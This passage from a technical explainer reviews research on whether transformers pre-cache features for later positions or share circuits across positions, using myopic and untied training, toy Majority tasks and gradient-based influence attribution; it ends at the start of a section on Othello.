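The probe results and the losses are strong evidence of pre-caching on this task. Circuit sharing can't explain the feature, because no position needs the sine of its own input for its own output. Wu and colleagues conclude that a transformer can't do well on this task without pre-caching, but they tested only one small architecture. A deeper or wider myopic model might learn the brute-force solution, since computing ten sines at position $n$ helps with the output at position $n$. The reported correlations suggest that the small myopic models had already learned a crude version of this solution.

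### Multiplication and filler tokens

Wu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training on multiplication, a task whose intermediate steps they had not designed. They trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, from scratch on 10 million problems. They made each digit a separate token, wrote numbers with the last digit first, and padded them with zeros to a fixed length. With the factors padded to four digits, $73 \times 45$ becomes "3 7 0 0 * 5 4 0 0 =", and the answer 3285 becomes "5 8 2 3 0 0 0 0".

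Both models multiplied numbers of up to three digits perfectly and failed almost completely on two eight-digit numbers, but they differed on problems in between. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the normal model got 99% of answers exactly right and the myopic model got 26%. When the first number had eight digits and the second had four, the normal model got 51% and the myopic model got 41%.

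The padding zeros made it possible to test an idea from Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), who studied whether transformers do hidden computation at filler tokens, which carry no information of their own. Because the numbers are written backwards, the zeros come after the digits that matter. When the model processes the zeros, it has already seen those digits and could begin computing the product. Myopic training doesn't reward this computation because it doesn't help predict another zero.

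For this test, Wu and colleagues limited both numbers to five digits and padded them to a length of either five or ten. The longer padding improved the normal model, which reached at least 99% accuracy for every combination of lengths. But it made the myopic model much worse, reducing its accuracy on two five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%.

The normal model's improvement is more informative than the myopic model's decline. The extra zeros add nothing to the problem, so they most likely help the normal model by giving it more positions at which to compute. Wu and colleagues suggest another possible cause for the myopic model's decline, which is that attention has more trouble finding the relevant digits in a longer input. They did not probe the residual stream at the zeros, so the experiment doesn't show which intermediate results the normal model stores there.

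Computation at filler tokens is hard to monitor because the text doesn't show it. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, since everything such a model computes at a position would serve its next-token prediction. Myopic training does remove the incentive to compute features at a position for later use, but the claim is too strong for models with shared weights, because circuit sharing can still produce features at positions where they don't help predict the next token.

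### Why many circuits depend on pre-caching

In the sine task, the useful feature doesn't help with the immediate output at any position. Rofin and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Direct learning can't produce such a feature, because computing it doesn't lower the loss at its own position. Circuit sharing can't produce it either, because the model would first have to learn the feature for immediate use at some position before shared weights could compute it at others. The training signal has to come from later positions that read the feature through attention, and myopic training blocks this signal.

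This affects many circuits with two or more attention layers, where a lower-layer head often computes something that only a higher-layer head can use, usually at a later position. For example, the previous-token head prepares a key for the induction head. If this preparation never improves the prediction at its own position, myopic training provides no gradient to develop it. Rofin and colleagues found that myopic models could not learn a toy task that needs such a circuit.

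A model can sometimes avoid the problem by computing everything at the position that needs the result, as in the brute-force solution to the sine task. This takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Each position has to compute ten sines itself, whereas with pre-caching, ten positions compute one sine each and every later position in range can reuse the results. If an intermediate result depends on others from still earlier positions, repeating the work also takes more layers.

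Rofin and colleagues say that pre-caching increases "expressivity", which usually means the range of functions a network can represent. But a myopically trained transformer can represent the same functions as a normal one, and someone could write a working induction circuit into its weights by hand. Myopic training instead limits which functions the transformer can learn. Using separate weights for earlier and later positions doesn't impose this limit, because gradients from later losses still flow back through attention.

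The argument also needs a stricter premise than the definition of a next-token-useless feature, because a half-trained model may learn such a feature directly. Myopic training is certain to provide no signal for a feature only if the feature never helps with an immediate prediction at any stage of training. Even then, a random network computes some features before training begins, and later layers may learn to use them. The sine task nearly meets the strict condition, but in ordinary text most simple features probably help predict the next token somewhere.

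### Two places to stop the gradient

Wu et al. and Rofin et al. both use the term myopic training, but they describe the stop-gradient differently. Wu et al. detach the past residual stream before the model computes keys and values from it. Rofin et al. write that it is enough to stop the gradient after computing the keys and values, for every token except the current one.

The difference affects the matrices that produce keys and values, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Consider one attention head, with $k_j = W_K r_j$ and $v_j = W_V r_j$. Let $a_{ij}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, $g_{ij}$ the derivative of $\ell_i$ with respect to the score $q_i \cdot k_j$, and $u_i$ the derivative of $\ell_i$ with respect to the head's output at position $i$. Through that output, the loss sends these gradients to the two matrices:

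$$\nabla_{W_K}\ell_i = \sum_{j \le i} g_{ij}\, q_i r_j^\top, \qquad \nabla_{W_V}\ell_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, u_i r_j^\top$$

Every term in these sums remains if the stop-gradient comes before the keys and values, but only the terms with $j = i$ remain if it comes after them. At position 64, the later placement leaves one term out of 64 in each sum.

Taken literally, the method that Rofin and colleagues describe removes more of the training signal. The query matrix would still learn from every position it attends to, but the key and value matrices would learn only from positions attending to themselves. The model would then have to read earlier positions with key and value matrices that were never trained to do so. Besides stopping earlier positions from preparing features for later ones, this would interfere with learning to use features that are already there. A myopia gap measured this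 way could overstate pre-caching and make breadcrumbs look less useful than they are.

The difference is clear in a model with a single attention layer, which receives only tokens and their places in the sequence from earlier positions. Wu and colleagues' method would stop later losses from adjusting how the model encodes those tokens, but the layer would still learn as usual. Placing the stop-gradient after the keys and values would also remove most of the signal the layer needs to learn what to attend to and what to copy.

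The published descriptions don't make clear whether the two experiments differed in this way. Rofin and colleagues present their method as the one Wu and colleagues proposed, and describe it as blocking all gradients from the loss at one position to the activations at others. That description fits both versions, depending on whether keys and values count as activations of the position they come from or as part of the later position's attention computation. Each group's released code would show which version it ran. The answer matters most for ordinary text, where Rofin and colleagues report a much larger gap than Wu and colleagues do. Some of that difference could come from where each experiment stopped the gradient.

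## Shared circuits and training with separate weights

Myopic training does not remove circuit sharing. Rofin and colleagues tested how much circuit sharing matters by training models with two sets of weights, one for the first part of each sequence and one for the rest.

### How a feature spreads between positions

Suppose a feature helps predict the next token at position $j$ but not at position $i$. The loss at $j$ trains the weights to compute it. The model applies the same weights at $i$, so the feature also appears there if the inputs they need are available, even though no loss rewards computing it at $i$.

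This transfer works in both directions along the sequence. The loss at position 9 changes the weights, which the model also uses at position 5 the next time it runs. A feature that is only useful late in a text can therefore show up near the start.

For example, an attention head might give equal weight to every token so far and copy each token's identity. After the ten tokens C A B C C A B C A C, its output represents 30% A, 20% B and 50% C, and an MLP layer can pick out C as the most frequent. After the first five tokens, the same head's output represents 20% A, 20% B and 60% C. Even if the task requires the most frequent token only after the tenth token, the model will also compute the most frequent token so far after the fifth, unless something switches the computation off.

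The model can switch the feature off at particular positions. Models like GPT-2 add a learned vector for each position to the token's encoding, so the same head can behave differently at positions 5 and 10. Training puts little pressure on the model to suppress a harmless feature, but if the feature interferes with the prediction at position 5, the loss there will favor suppressing it.

Transformers can also fail to share a computation that would be useful at many positions. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network on tasks such as adding up a sequence of numbers modulo a fixed number. Longer sequences put the answer at a later position, so a general method has to work at many positions. The transformers learned separate solutions for different lengths, and what little they shared across lengths could even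 be harmful. Recurrent networks, which update one state token by token, did transfer what they learned from one length to another. These tasks require combining every number in the sequence, so the result probably applies less to simple local features such as "preceded by *cat*", but it shows that using the same weights at every position doesn't guarantee a shared circuit.

### Two sets of weights

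Rofin and colleagues call their method $m$-untied training. They choose a position $m$ and use one set of weights before it and another after it. The model then works as follows:

1. The first set processes the early positions and produces keys and values in every attention layer.
2. The second set processes the later positions. Its queries match against the first set's keys as well as its own, so it can read from the whole sequence.
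3. In the backward pass, the later losses train the second set directly. They also send gradient through the first set's keys and values, and so train the first set.

The boundary between the two sets of weights falls where the feature becomes useful. If a feature helps only after the boundary, the first set can no longer learn it as a by-product of what the second set computes at its own positions. The remaining training signal for the feature comes from later positions that read from the early ones.

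Adding myopic training removes this signal too, so nothing after the boundary affects how the first set learns. Rofin and colleagues compare this model to a split-brain patient, whose two hemispheres can't communicate. The comparison applies only to training, because in the forward pass the second set still uses the first set's keys and values.

### Majority and Conditioned Majority

The experiment uses two tasks with sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of three, here called A, B and C. The first ten tokens are random and the last ten are answers. In **Majority**, the answer is the most frequent of the random tokens. In **Conditioned Majority**, it is the token that most often immediately follows an A. If several tokens tie, each answer is a random choice among them.

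The same random tokens can give different answers:

| Task | Random tokens | Reason | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | C A B C C A B C A C | C occurs five times, A three times and B twice | C C C … |
| Conditioned Majority | C A B C C A B C A C | B follows A twice and C follows A once | B B B … |

For Majority, Rofin and colleagues study the feature "the most frequent token so far". For Conditioned Majority, they study "the preceding token is A", which is true at the third, seventh and tenth tokens in the example. The next token is random at the first nine positions, so neither feature helps until the tenth, where the model has to predict the first answer.

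The tasks differ in what the tenth position needs from the earlier ones. In Majority, it needs only the tokens, since a single attention head can count them whether or not the third position has computed a running count.

Conditioned Majority requires a circuit similar to an induction head. A head in the first layer records at each position whether the preceding token was A, and a head in the second layer finds the positions that follow an A and counts the tokens there. The record at the third position therefore doesn't help predict the fourth token, but it is useful seven positions later.

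Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with a residual stream of 128 dimensions on 102,400 sequences, using ten random seeds. They compared normal and myopic training, each with tied weights (one set) and untied weights (two sets, with $m = 10$). The table gives accuracy on the first answer, which is the hardest because the model can copy the later answers from it.

| Training | Routes available besides direct learning | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
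|---|---|---:|---:|
| Normal, tied | Pre-caching and circuit sharing | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Normal, untied | Pre-caching | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Myopic, tied | Circuit sharing | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.76 ± 0.01 |
| Myopic, untied | Neither | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.76 ± 0.09 |

The perfect scores must count any tied token as correct. About 17% of random ten-token sequences have a tie for the most frequent token, and no model can predict which of the tied tokens will come first.

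### Why blocking the future gradient matters on only one task

On Conditioned Majority, using separate weights does not lower accuracy, but myopic training lowers it by about a quarter, whether the weights are tied or separate. This fits the argument that a circuit with two attention layers needs pre-caching.

A score of 0.76 still reflects some learning. By a rough calculation, always giving the same answer would be right about half the time, because ties are common. The myopic models may have learned to count all the tokens and guess the overall majority, which is a reasonable guess because the tokens after A are a sample of the whole sequence.

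The failure of the tied myopic model is surprising because that model does get some direct signal for the feature. At the tenth position, whether the tenth token counts towards the answer depends on whether the ninth token was A. The model could learn the feature there, compute it at earlier positions through circuit sharing, and then learn to read it from those positions.

In practice, 3,000 training steps of this weak signal were not enough for the models to learn the circuit. If Rofin and colleagues placed the stop-gradient after the keys and values, that may also have contributed to the failure. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a myopic model could learn the circuit.

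On Majority, only the model with both mechanisms removed scores below 1.00, and Rofin and colleagues consider even that model to have solved the task. Its first set of weights has nothing to learn except that the three tokens are equally likely, so its keys and values may stay close to random functions of the tokens. But these functions still give a different result for each token, so the second set can learn to tell the tokens apart and count them. The slight drop in accuracy may come from the poor inputs to the second set, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the answer depends on the running majority at earlier positions.

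### Which models represent the features

To test whether circuit sharing produced the feature at positions that didn't need it, Rofin and colleagues used linear probes on the residual stream after the first layer, because accuracy on Majority can't show this. They scored each probe by the correlation between its predictions and the feature's true value.

On both tasks, the models with neither pre-caching nor circuit sharing represented the feature least reliably during the random tokens. Allowing either mechanism improved the probe scores.

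Comparing the two myopic models on Majority gives the clearest evidence for circuit sharing. In both, later losses can't train earlier positions through attention. The tied model still represents the running majority better than the untied model, even though this doesn't help with next-token prediction until the tenth token. By design, the models differ only in that the tied model uses the same weights at early positions as at later ones, where the weights are trained to find the majority.

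The improvement from pre-caching on Majority is harder to interpret. Later positions don't need the running counts from earlier positions, but gradient still flows back from later positions to earlier ones, and a model may learn to use the count at the ninth position as a good estimate of the final count.

The feature may also be partly present before any training. Attention in a newly initialised transformer is usually close to uniform, so a head already produces a rough mixture of the tokens so far, and a probe may be able to recover the majority from it. Comparing the four models is therefore more informative than looking at any one model's score.

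### The untied model did better than the tied one

Among the normally trained models on Conditioned Majority, the untied one represented "the preceding token is A" better than the tied one. If circuit sharing simply gave useful features extra training, removing it should have made this feature weaker. The untied model's accuracy was also slightly higher, but the difference between 1.00 and 0.99 ± 0.02 is too small to mean much.

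Rofin and colleagues suggest that the tied model learned a less robust solution, possibly a shortcut, because of shared gradients from the answer part of the sequence. Their influence scores are consistent with this, since pre-caching built the feature in the untied model while the tied model showed no clear pattern. They consider this explanation likely but did not test the shortcut directly.

The task's structure may be one source of conflict. The model can get nine of the ten answers by copying the previous answer, so most of the losses in the answer part reward copying. With tied weights, these losses train the same heads that would otherwise learn to record whether the preceding token was A. With untied weights, the first set only has to give the random tokens equal probabilities, so it can compute whatever is useful to the second set. The one-weight example with $x_2 = -2$ had a similar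 conflict.

High accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut here. Ten random tokens can form only $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences. If Rofin and colleagues drew the 102,400 training sequences independently, the training set contains about four fifths of them, so most test sequences would begin with a ten-token sequence the model had already seen. A partly memorised solution could then score nearly as well as a general circuit. Longer sequences would test this better, as would removing the feature from the tied model to see whether its answers change.

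### What else changes when the weights are separate

Untying also doubles the number of weights in the two layers, from about 390,000 to 790,000 with the dimensions that Rofin and colleagues report. Each position still passes through a network of the same size, but the two sets of weights can specialise. The untied model's better representation on Conditioned Majority could come from this extra capacity as well as from the absence of conflicting gradients.

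Each set of weights also learns from fewer positions. A tied model trains all its weights on every loss in the sequence. In the untied model, each set makes only about half of the predictions, although under normal training later losses also reach the first set through attention. Learning from fewer positions would tend to slow training and could make circuit sharing look more important than it is. The extra capacity may have the opposite effect, and the experiment can't separate the two.

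Untied training also still allows circuit sharing between positions on the same side of the boundary. In a normally trained untied model, the loss on the first answer can train the first set of weights through what the model reads from the seventh position. The same weights then produce the feature at the third position, even if the model never reads it there. The feature appears at the third position through circuit sharing, although the weights came to produce it through pre-caching at the seventh. The "pre-caching only" condition therefore includes circuit sharing among the early positions.

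The exact boundary matters for the same reason. The model predicts the first answer at the tenth position, so training directly pushes the weights used there to learn the feature. Rofin and colleagues' notation, $\theta_{\leqslant m}$ and $\theta_{\geqslant m}$, doesn't show which set those weights belong to. But they write that in the myopic untied model, the first set doesn't depend on data after token $m$, which is only true if the second set handles the tenth position. If the first set handled it, circuit sharing could spread the feature back to the first nine positions even in this model, which is supposed to have neither mechanism.

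One control would use one set of weights at odd positions and another at even positions. This model would have as many parameters as the untied one, and each set would make about half of the predictions. But each set would cover both positions where the feature helps and positions where it doesn't, so circuit sharing could still happen. If the alternating model represented the running majority better than a model with the usual boundary, the difference would be harder to attribute to capacity or the amount of data.

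These tasks also have a clean boundary between positions where a feature is useless and positions where it is useful, which ordinary text lacks. If each half of a document had its own weights, both halves would still contain many positions of each kind, so each set of weights could learn the feature independently.

### Models that don't use the same weights everywhere

Some later models use separate weights for practical reasons. *PrefillShare* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does so to let several specialised language models share the processing of the same prompt. A frozen pretrained model processes the prompt, and a separately fine-tuned copy reads the frozen model's keys and values and generates the answer. No gradient flows from the answer into the weights that process the prompt. During fine-tuning, this resembles the myopic untied setup, with the boundary at the end of the prompt.

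PrefillShare worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning, scoring within 1% of it on the main maths, coding and tool-use tests. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 25.9% before fine-tuning, 71.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 71.4% with PrefillShare. But accuracy collapsed when Woo and colleagues gave an ordinary fine-tuned model most or all of its prompt keys and values from the original model, so the second set of weights has to be trained to use the keys and values the first set produces.

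The result suggests that, once a model has been pretrained, these tasks need little new precomputation in the prompt. It doesn't mean that pre-caching and circuit sharing are unnecessary, because both sets of weights began as the same pretrained model. That model had learned in the normal way, and its keys and values already contained many useful features, whereas the toy models had to learn everything from random weights.

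Other models choose weights by the kind of input instead of by position. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes two such designs. In one, images and text share attention layers but have separate feed-forward layers. In the other, a mixture of experts, a learned router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. A feature learned in one expert wouldn't automatically appear at positions whose tokens go to other experts, but a previous-token head in a shared attention layer could still work at every position.

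*Mixture-of-Mamba* (2025) modifies Mamba to use separate weights for different kinds of input, such as text and images. The modified model reached a lower loss on images than the version with fully shared weights at every size tested. Sharing weights may therefore hurt performance when the inputs are very different, although the parameters added by separate weights could also explain some of the improvement. The comparison doesn't test sharing across positions, because text tokens at different positions still go through the same weights.

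## Dividing the credit for a feature within one training run

Myopic and untied training show what happens when part of the training signal is missing, but each produces a different model from normal training. To find which part of the signal builds a feature in a normal run, Rofin and colleagues use an attribution method that repeats the run and measures, at every batch, how far each part of the gradient moves the feature towards its final form.

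### Feature mismatch and influence

Let $\theta^*$ be the weights at the end of training, $\theta$ the weights at some earlier stage, and $w$ the direction of a feature at one layer and position. The **feature mismatch** on an input $x$ is

$$R(x \mid \theta, \theta^*, w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle w, r_{\theta}(x)\rangle - \langle w, r_{\theta^*}(x)\rangle\big)^2$$

where $r_\theta(x)$ is the residual stream at that point in a model with weights $\theta$. The mismatch is zero when the feature has the same value as in the finished model.

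The **influence** of a vector $G$ is the rate at which the mismatch changes as the weights move along $G$. By the chain rule, this is an inner product:

$$I(\theta, x \mid w, \theta^*, G) = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon} R(x \mid \theta + \varepsilon G, \theta^*, w)\Big|_{\varepsilon = 0} = \langle \nabla_\theta R, G \rangle$$

Setting $G$ to the direct, pre-cached or shared part of the gradient gives the influence of that part. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so when the influence is positive, that part of the step lowers the mismatch and helps build the feature. When the influence is negative, that part pushes the feature away from its final form.

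The **integrated influence** of a part is the sum of its influences over the run, $\tilde{I}_{c}(w) = \sum_t I_{c}(w, \theta_t)$, where $c$ stands for direct, pre-cached or shared. Suppose training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts the gradient of each batch times a small step size $\eta$. Then

$$R(x \mid \theta_0, \theta^*, w) \approx \eta\,\big(\tilde{I}_{\text{direct}} + \tilde{I}_{\text{pre-cached}} + \tilde{I}_{\text{shared}}\big)$$

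The left side is the mismatch before training. Since the mismatch ends at zero, the left side also equals the total decrease, which the right side divides among the three parts.

### Running the same training twice

The direction $w$ comes from a probe on the finished model, so it isn't available during the first run. Rofin and colleagues therefore train the model twice:

1. Train the model normally and save the final weights $\theta^*$.
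2. Fit linear probes to the residual stream of the final model. Each probe gives a direction $w$ for one feature at one layer and position.
3. Start again from the same initial weights, with the same random seed and the same order of training data.
4. At each batch, compute the feature's value in the current model and in the frozen final model. This gives the mismatch, and a backward pass gives its gradient $\nabla_\theta R$.
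5. Split the training gradient into its three parts with the stop-gradient, and take the inner product of each part with $\nabla_\theta R$.
6. Add the results to three running totals, then update the weights exactly as in the first run.

Saving every part of the gradient during the first run would avoid the second one, but Rofin and colleagues judged that this would take far too much disk space.

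The second run is also much slower than the first. It needs stop-gradient passes for each layer and position, plus a backward pass for $\nabla_\theta R$ for each feature. Covering both layers and all 20 positions of a toy model for 3,000 batches would take 120,000 separate decompositions. Rofin and colleagues did not attempt this for a large language model, where even one extra training run is very expensive.

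The replay must also reproduce the first run closely. Rounding and the order of operations on a graphics processor can make two runs with the same seed diverge. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that such effects contributed little to the error of a related method. Comparing the final weights of the two runs would be a simple check.

The falls in mismatch add up over the run only if the mismatch is measured on the same inputs at every step. The left side of Rofin and colleagues' formula uses a fixed input, but in practice they measure the mismatch on each new training batch. A step may reduce the mismatch more on the examples it was computed from than on others, which could inflate the influences. Measuring the mismatch on a fixed set of held-out sequences would avoid this.

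### The one-weight example

The one-weight model from earlier illustrates the method. Its feature is $r_1$, which equals the weight because $x_1 = 1$. We call the weight $\theta$ here because $w$ now stands for a feature's direction. Training takes $\theta$ from 0 to $\theta^* = 1$, so the mismatch is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$. At the start, the mismatch is 0.5 and its gradient is $-1$.

The loss gradient at the start was $-9$, of which $-3$ was pre-cached and $-6$ shared. Multiplying by the mismatch gradient gives influences of 3 and 6. With a step size of 0.01, the method predicts these changes:

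| Part | Gradient | Influence | Predicted fall in mismatch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pre-cached | −3 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Shared | −6 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Total | −9 | 9 | 0.09 |

The step takes the weight from 0 to 0.09. The new mismatch is $\frac{1}{2}(0.91)^2 \approx 0.414$, so the actual fall is about 0.086.

The prediction is slightly too large because it is a first-order approximation. It assumes that the mismatch falls at its initial rate throughout the step, but the rate slows as the weight approaches 1. The difference is exactly $\frac{1}{2}(0.09)^2 = 0.00405$.

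These errors add up over the whole run, so the predicted falls sum to about 0.524, while the true total is 0.5. With a step size of 0.001, the sum is 0.502. With the step size of $1/9$ used earlier, one step takes the weight to 1, and the method predicts a fall of 1, twice the true amount. The division is still one third and two thirds in all these cases because both parts keep the same proportions. In a larger network the proportions change during training, so errors that are bigger at some steps than at others could distort the division too.

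The same problem arose in older methods. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divided the fall in a network's loss among its weights by multiplying each weight's movement by its gradient. In nine training set-ups for image classifiers, this first-order estimate overstated the total fall in loss by 75% to more than 4,000%. They reduced the error to below 1% by averaging the gradients at the beginning, middle and end of each step in the ratio 1:4:1, and dividing a step into smaller ones where necessary. In the one-weight example, this average changes the mismatch gradient from $-1$ to $-0.955$, which gives the correct fall of 0.08595.

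Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, got a better result with TracIn, their method for crediting training examples with a fall in the loss on one test example. In a small network for recognising digits, the predicted and actual changes in the loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. A correlation can be this high even when the estimates are consistently too large, so the two findings don't conflict.

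Rofin and colleagues do not report how closely their summed influences match the actual fall in mismatch, so the size of the error is unknown. This comparison would be easy to add to the second training run. The errors in Lan and colleagues' experiments can't simply be carried over, because they concern the loss, which may curve more sharply than the mismatch.

TracIn also has a version that needs less computation because it uses only a few saved checkpoints instead of every step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that this can make the estimates less accurate. The same shortcut could make Rofin and colleagues' method practical for larger models, but it might miss a circuit that forms quickly between two checkpoints.

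### The correction for Adam

Rofin and colleagues trained their models with Adam, as most researchers do. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. The first moment, $m_t$, averages recent gradients, and the second moment, $v_t$, averages their squares. Each weight's update is proportional to $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, so large gradients don't produce correspondingly large updates.

Adam's step can't be divided simply among the three parts of the gradient. The second moment is computed from the squared gradient, and the square of a sum contains products of its terms, so the second moment depends on all three parts together. Running Adam separately on each part would give three steps that don't add up to the real one.

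Rofin and colleagues solve this by keeping a separate first moment for each part and one second moment for the full gradient:

$$m_t^{(c)} = \beta_1 m_{t-1}^{(c)} + (1-\beta_1)\,\nabla_\theta \ell_c, \qquad \Delta\theta_t^{(c)} = -\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t}+\epsilon} \cdot \frac{m_t^{(c)}}{1-\beta_1^t}$$

Here $\beta_1$ sets how slowly the first moment changes, $\hat{v}_t$ is the second moment corrected for starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The three first moments add up to the ordinary first moment because averaging is linear. All three are then multiplied by the same factor, so the three steps add up exactly to Adam's step.

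This split is exact but still a convention. Adam's first step divides the gradient by its own size, which leaves only its sign, so in the one-weight example the weight moves by 0.01 whether the gradient is $-9$, $-3$ or $-6$. The rule gives a third of this movement to the pre-cached part and two thirds to the shared part, but either part alone would have moved the weight by the full 0.01. The rule divides the actual step and doesn't give the step Adam would have taken if one part had been missing.

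There is also a problem with the signs in the published formulas. For SGD, Rofin and colleagues put the gradient into the influence formula, so a positive result means that the part helped. For Adam, they put in the signed step, which points the other way, so the same formula gives a negative result when the part helped. Their discussion of the results treats positive influence as helpful throughout, so the Adam version probably needs a minus sign. With that correction, one formula covers both optimisers:

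$$I_c = -\langle \nabla_\theta R,\, \Delta\theta^{(c)} \rangle$$

For SGD, this is the earlier influence multiplied by the step size. In every result below, a positive value means that the part moved the feature towards its final form.

Later work on crediting training examples supports taking the optimiser into account. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated each example's contribution by retraining a model on many subsets of the data. The values for SGD and Adam had a correlation of only about 0.06. To divide the credit within a single Adam run, they held part of the optimiser's state fixed so that the contributions add up, much as Rofin and colleagues use a common second moment.

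Deng and colleagues estimated how removing an example from one step would change the finished model, following the effect through both of Adam's moments and all later steps. For GPT-2, their estimates had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 with the results of retraining without the example, compared with 0.37 to 0.48 for a method that assumed SGD. But the estimates became less accurate as the learning rate rose. On a small digit-recognition network, the correlation fell from 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 to 0.21 at 0.001, the rate Rofin and colleagues used for their toy models. Rofin and colleagues avoid some of this error by measuring only the immediate effect of each step, but their scores therefore leave out its later effects.

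*Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026) argues for examining gradients instead of the optimiser's steps. In networks trained on modular arithmetic, gradient directions matched the formation of features more closely than the directions of weight updates did. Rofin and colleagues need the actual steps because they aim to explain changes that occurred in a particular run.

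### What the final probe direction can miss

The mismatch compares a half-trained model with the finished one along a direction whose meaning is known only in the finished one. A model might first represent "preceded by *cat*" along one direction and later move it to another. Most of the credit would then go to the signal that moved the feature rather than the one that created it. The method also can't detect a feature that helped during training but disappeared by the end, since no probe on the final model would find it.

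Mismatch can also fall without the model learning to represent the feature. Suppose that in the finished model, the projection onto $w$ is 5 for plural subjects and 4 for singular ones, and that at the start of training it is 0 for both. With equal numbers of each, the average mismatch is 10.25. If training first raises both projections to 4.5, the mismatch drops to 0.125. Whatever caused this shift gets almost 99% of the credit, although the projection is still the same for plural and singular subjects. Subtracting each model's average projection before comparing the models would solve this problem, but the published definition does not include that step.

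The influence scores also depend on the quality of the probe. Their target is the finished model's projection onto $w$, which may track the true feature only roughly. If the probe relies partly on another property correlated with the feature, the scores also describe how the model learned that correlated property.

### Influence on the two toy tasks

Majority and Conditioned Majority allow a partial check of the method, because the structure of each task suggests which part should matter. In both tasks, the feature doesn't help predict the next token until the tenth position.

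Rofin and colleagues found that the feature "the most frequent token so far" was mainly shared during the random tokens in the Majority task, and that this pattern reversed at the tenth position. The task should produce this result because later positions don't need the earlier running counts. It also agrees with the probe results for the myopic models.

On Conditioned Majority, the feature "the preceding token is A" should be pre-cached, because a second attention layer needs it at later positions. The influence scores showed this clearly only in the untied model. The tied model showed no clear pattern, which is consistent with the shortcut that Rofin and colleagues suspect.

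The tied result could also occur if the shared gradients from the answer positions push the feature back and forth and hide a smaller but steady pre-cached contribution.

The method gave the expected answer in two of the three cases, and the third is ambiguous. This is useful support, but both tasks are very simple, and neither has independently known values for each part's contribution to compare with the scores.

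### Attribution and ablation

Rofin and colleagues present attribution and ablation as complementary. Attribution estimates what pushed a feature towards its final form in one run. Ablation tests whether training can produce the feature, or solve the task, without one kind of signal. The results can differ because removing a signal changes the rest of training.

In the one-weight example, the pre-cached part receives a third of the credit. But if myopic training removes it, the weight still reaches 1, though more slowly. With a step size of 0.01, the mismatch takes 38 steps instead of 25 to fall below 1% of its initial value. Someone who compared only the finished models would conclude that the pre-cached signal had no effect.

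Removing the shared part means giving the two positions separate weights, both starting at 0. Position 1's weight then ends at 0.6 and position 2's at 1.2. The output is still exactly 3, so the task doesn't need the shared part either, but $r_1$ reaches only 60% of its usual value. An ablation can therefore appear to matter when researchers measure the feature but not when they measure the model's performance.

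Lan and colleagues found that a layer's negative score in one training run did not determine whether the network would train better with that layer frozen. In a ResNet image classifier, changes to the first and last layers' weights raised the loss on average over the run, so both layers had negative scores. Freezing the first layer at its initial weights prevented this harm, but the other layers then contributed less to lowering the loss, and the network did no better. Freezing the last layer also made the other layers contribute less, but the network improved.

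Garima and colleagues describe a similar problem with training examples. If a dataset contains several near copies of an example, deleting one may have no effect, even though the copies together had a large influence. The same problem arises when two routes can each build the same feature. Removing one leaves the other, so you have to remove both to see that the feature depended on them. This is why the myopic untied models are important in Rofin and colleagues' experiments.

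The same pattern appears when researchers trace circuits to training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which examples most influenced the formation of induction heads in Pythia, a family of open language models. They used influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving an example slightly more weight, and did not add up steps over a run. Highly repetitive text such as LaTeX and XML ranked near the top. Chen and colleagues then retrained models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, leaving out or repeating the most influential examples, which made up at most 10% of the data. Leaving them out made the heads form later or more weakly, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random examples had little effect.

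These experiments confirm that the estimates found examples that mattered. But those examples mainly affected how fast the heads formed, because the model could also learn to form them from much of the remaining data. The heads eventually reached similar strengths with or without the influential examples, and they still developed to some extent when Chen and colleagues blocked the gradients from a random 95% of examples.

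*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) extends Lan and colleagues' approach by dividing each example's changes in loss along chosen directions in weight space and adding a second-order term to account for curvature. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses a language model's internal features to build a simple model of when it refuses requests, then traces that simple model to individual fine-tuning examples. Neither method separates the next token's contribution to the training signal from that of later tokens, so neither can distinguish pre-caching from circuit sharing.

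Attribution can also give a necessary signal a small score. For example, a signal might act briefly early in training to start a circuit that other signals then complete. Those later signals would receive most of the credit, even though they could not have formed the circuit without the first one. This is one possible reason why myopic training hurt the tied models on Conditioned Majority, even though the influence scores for the normal tied model did not single out pre-caching. Plotting the influence at each step, instead of only its sum, could test this explanation.

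Researchers can detect compensation directly by also applying attribution to an ablated run. In the one-weight example, the shared part's predicted contribution rises from about 0.35 in the normal run to 0.52 in the myopic one, as it replaces the pre-cached part's contribution. In larger models, the same comparison would show whether circuit sharing makes up for missing pre-caching in tasks where either can produce a feature.

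## Board-state features in a model trained on Othello

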